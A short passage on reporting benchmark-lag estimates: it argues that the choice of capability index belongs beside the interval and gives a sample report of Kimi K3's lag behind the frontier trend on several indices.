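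The choice of index moves the estimate by more than the whole half-width of the interval, so it has to appear in the published sentence beside the interval. An honest report could print this:

Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier's trend line on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, based on data as of 1 September. The 90% interval is three to seven months and accounts only for chance error. A trend comparison on the Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of about three months. On research-level mathematics, Kimi K3 trailed by more than seven months.
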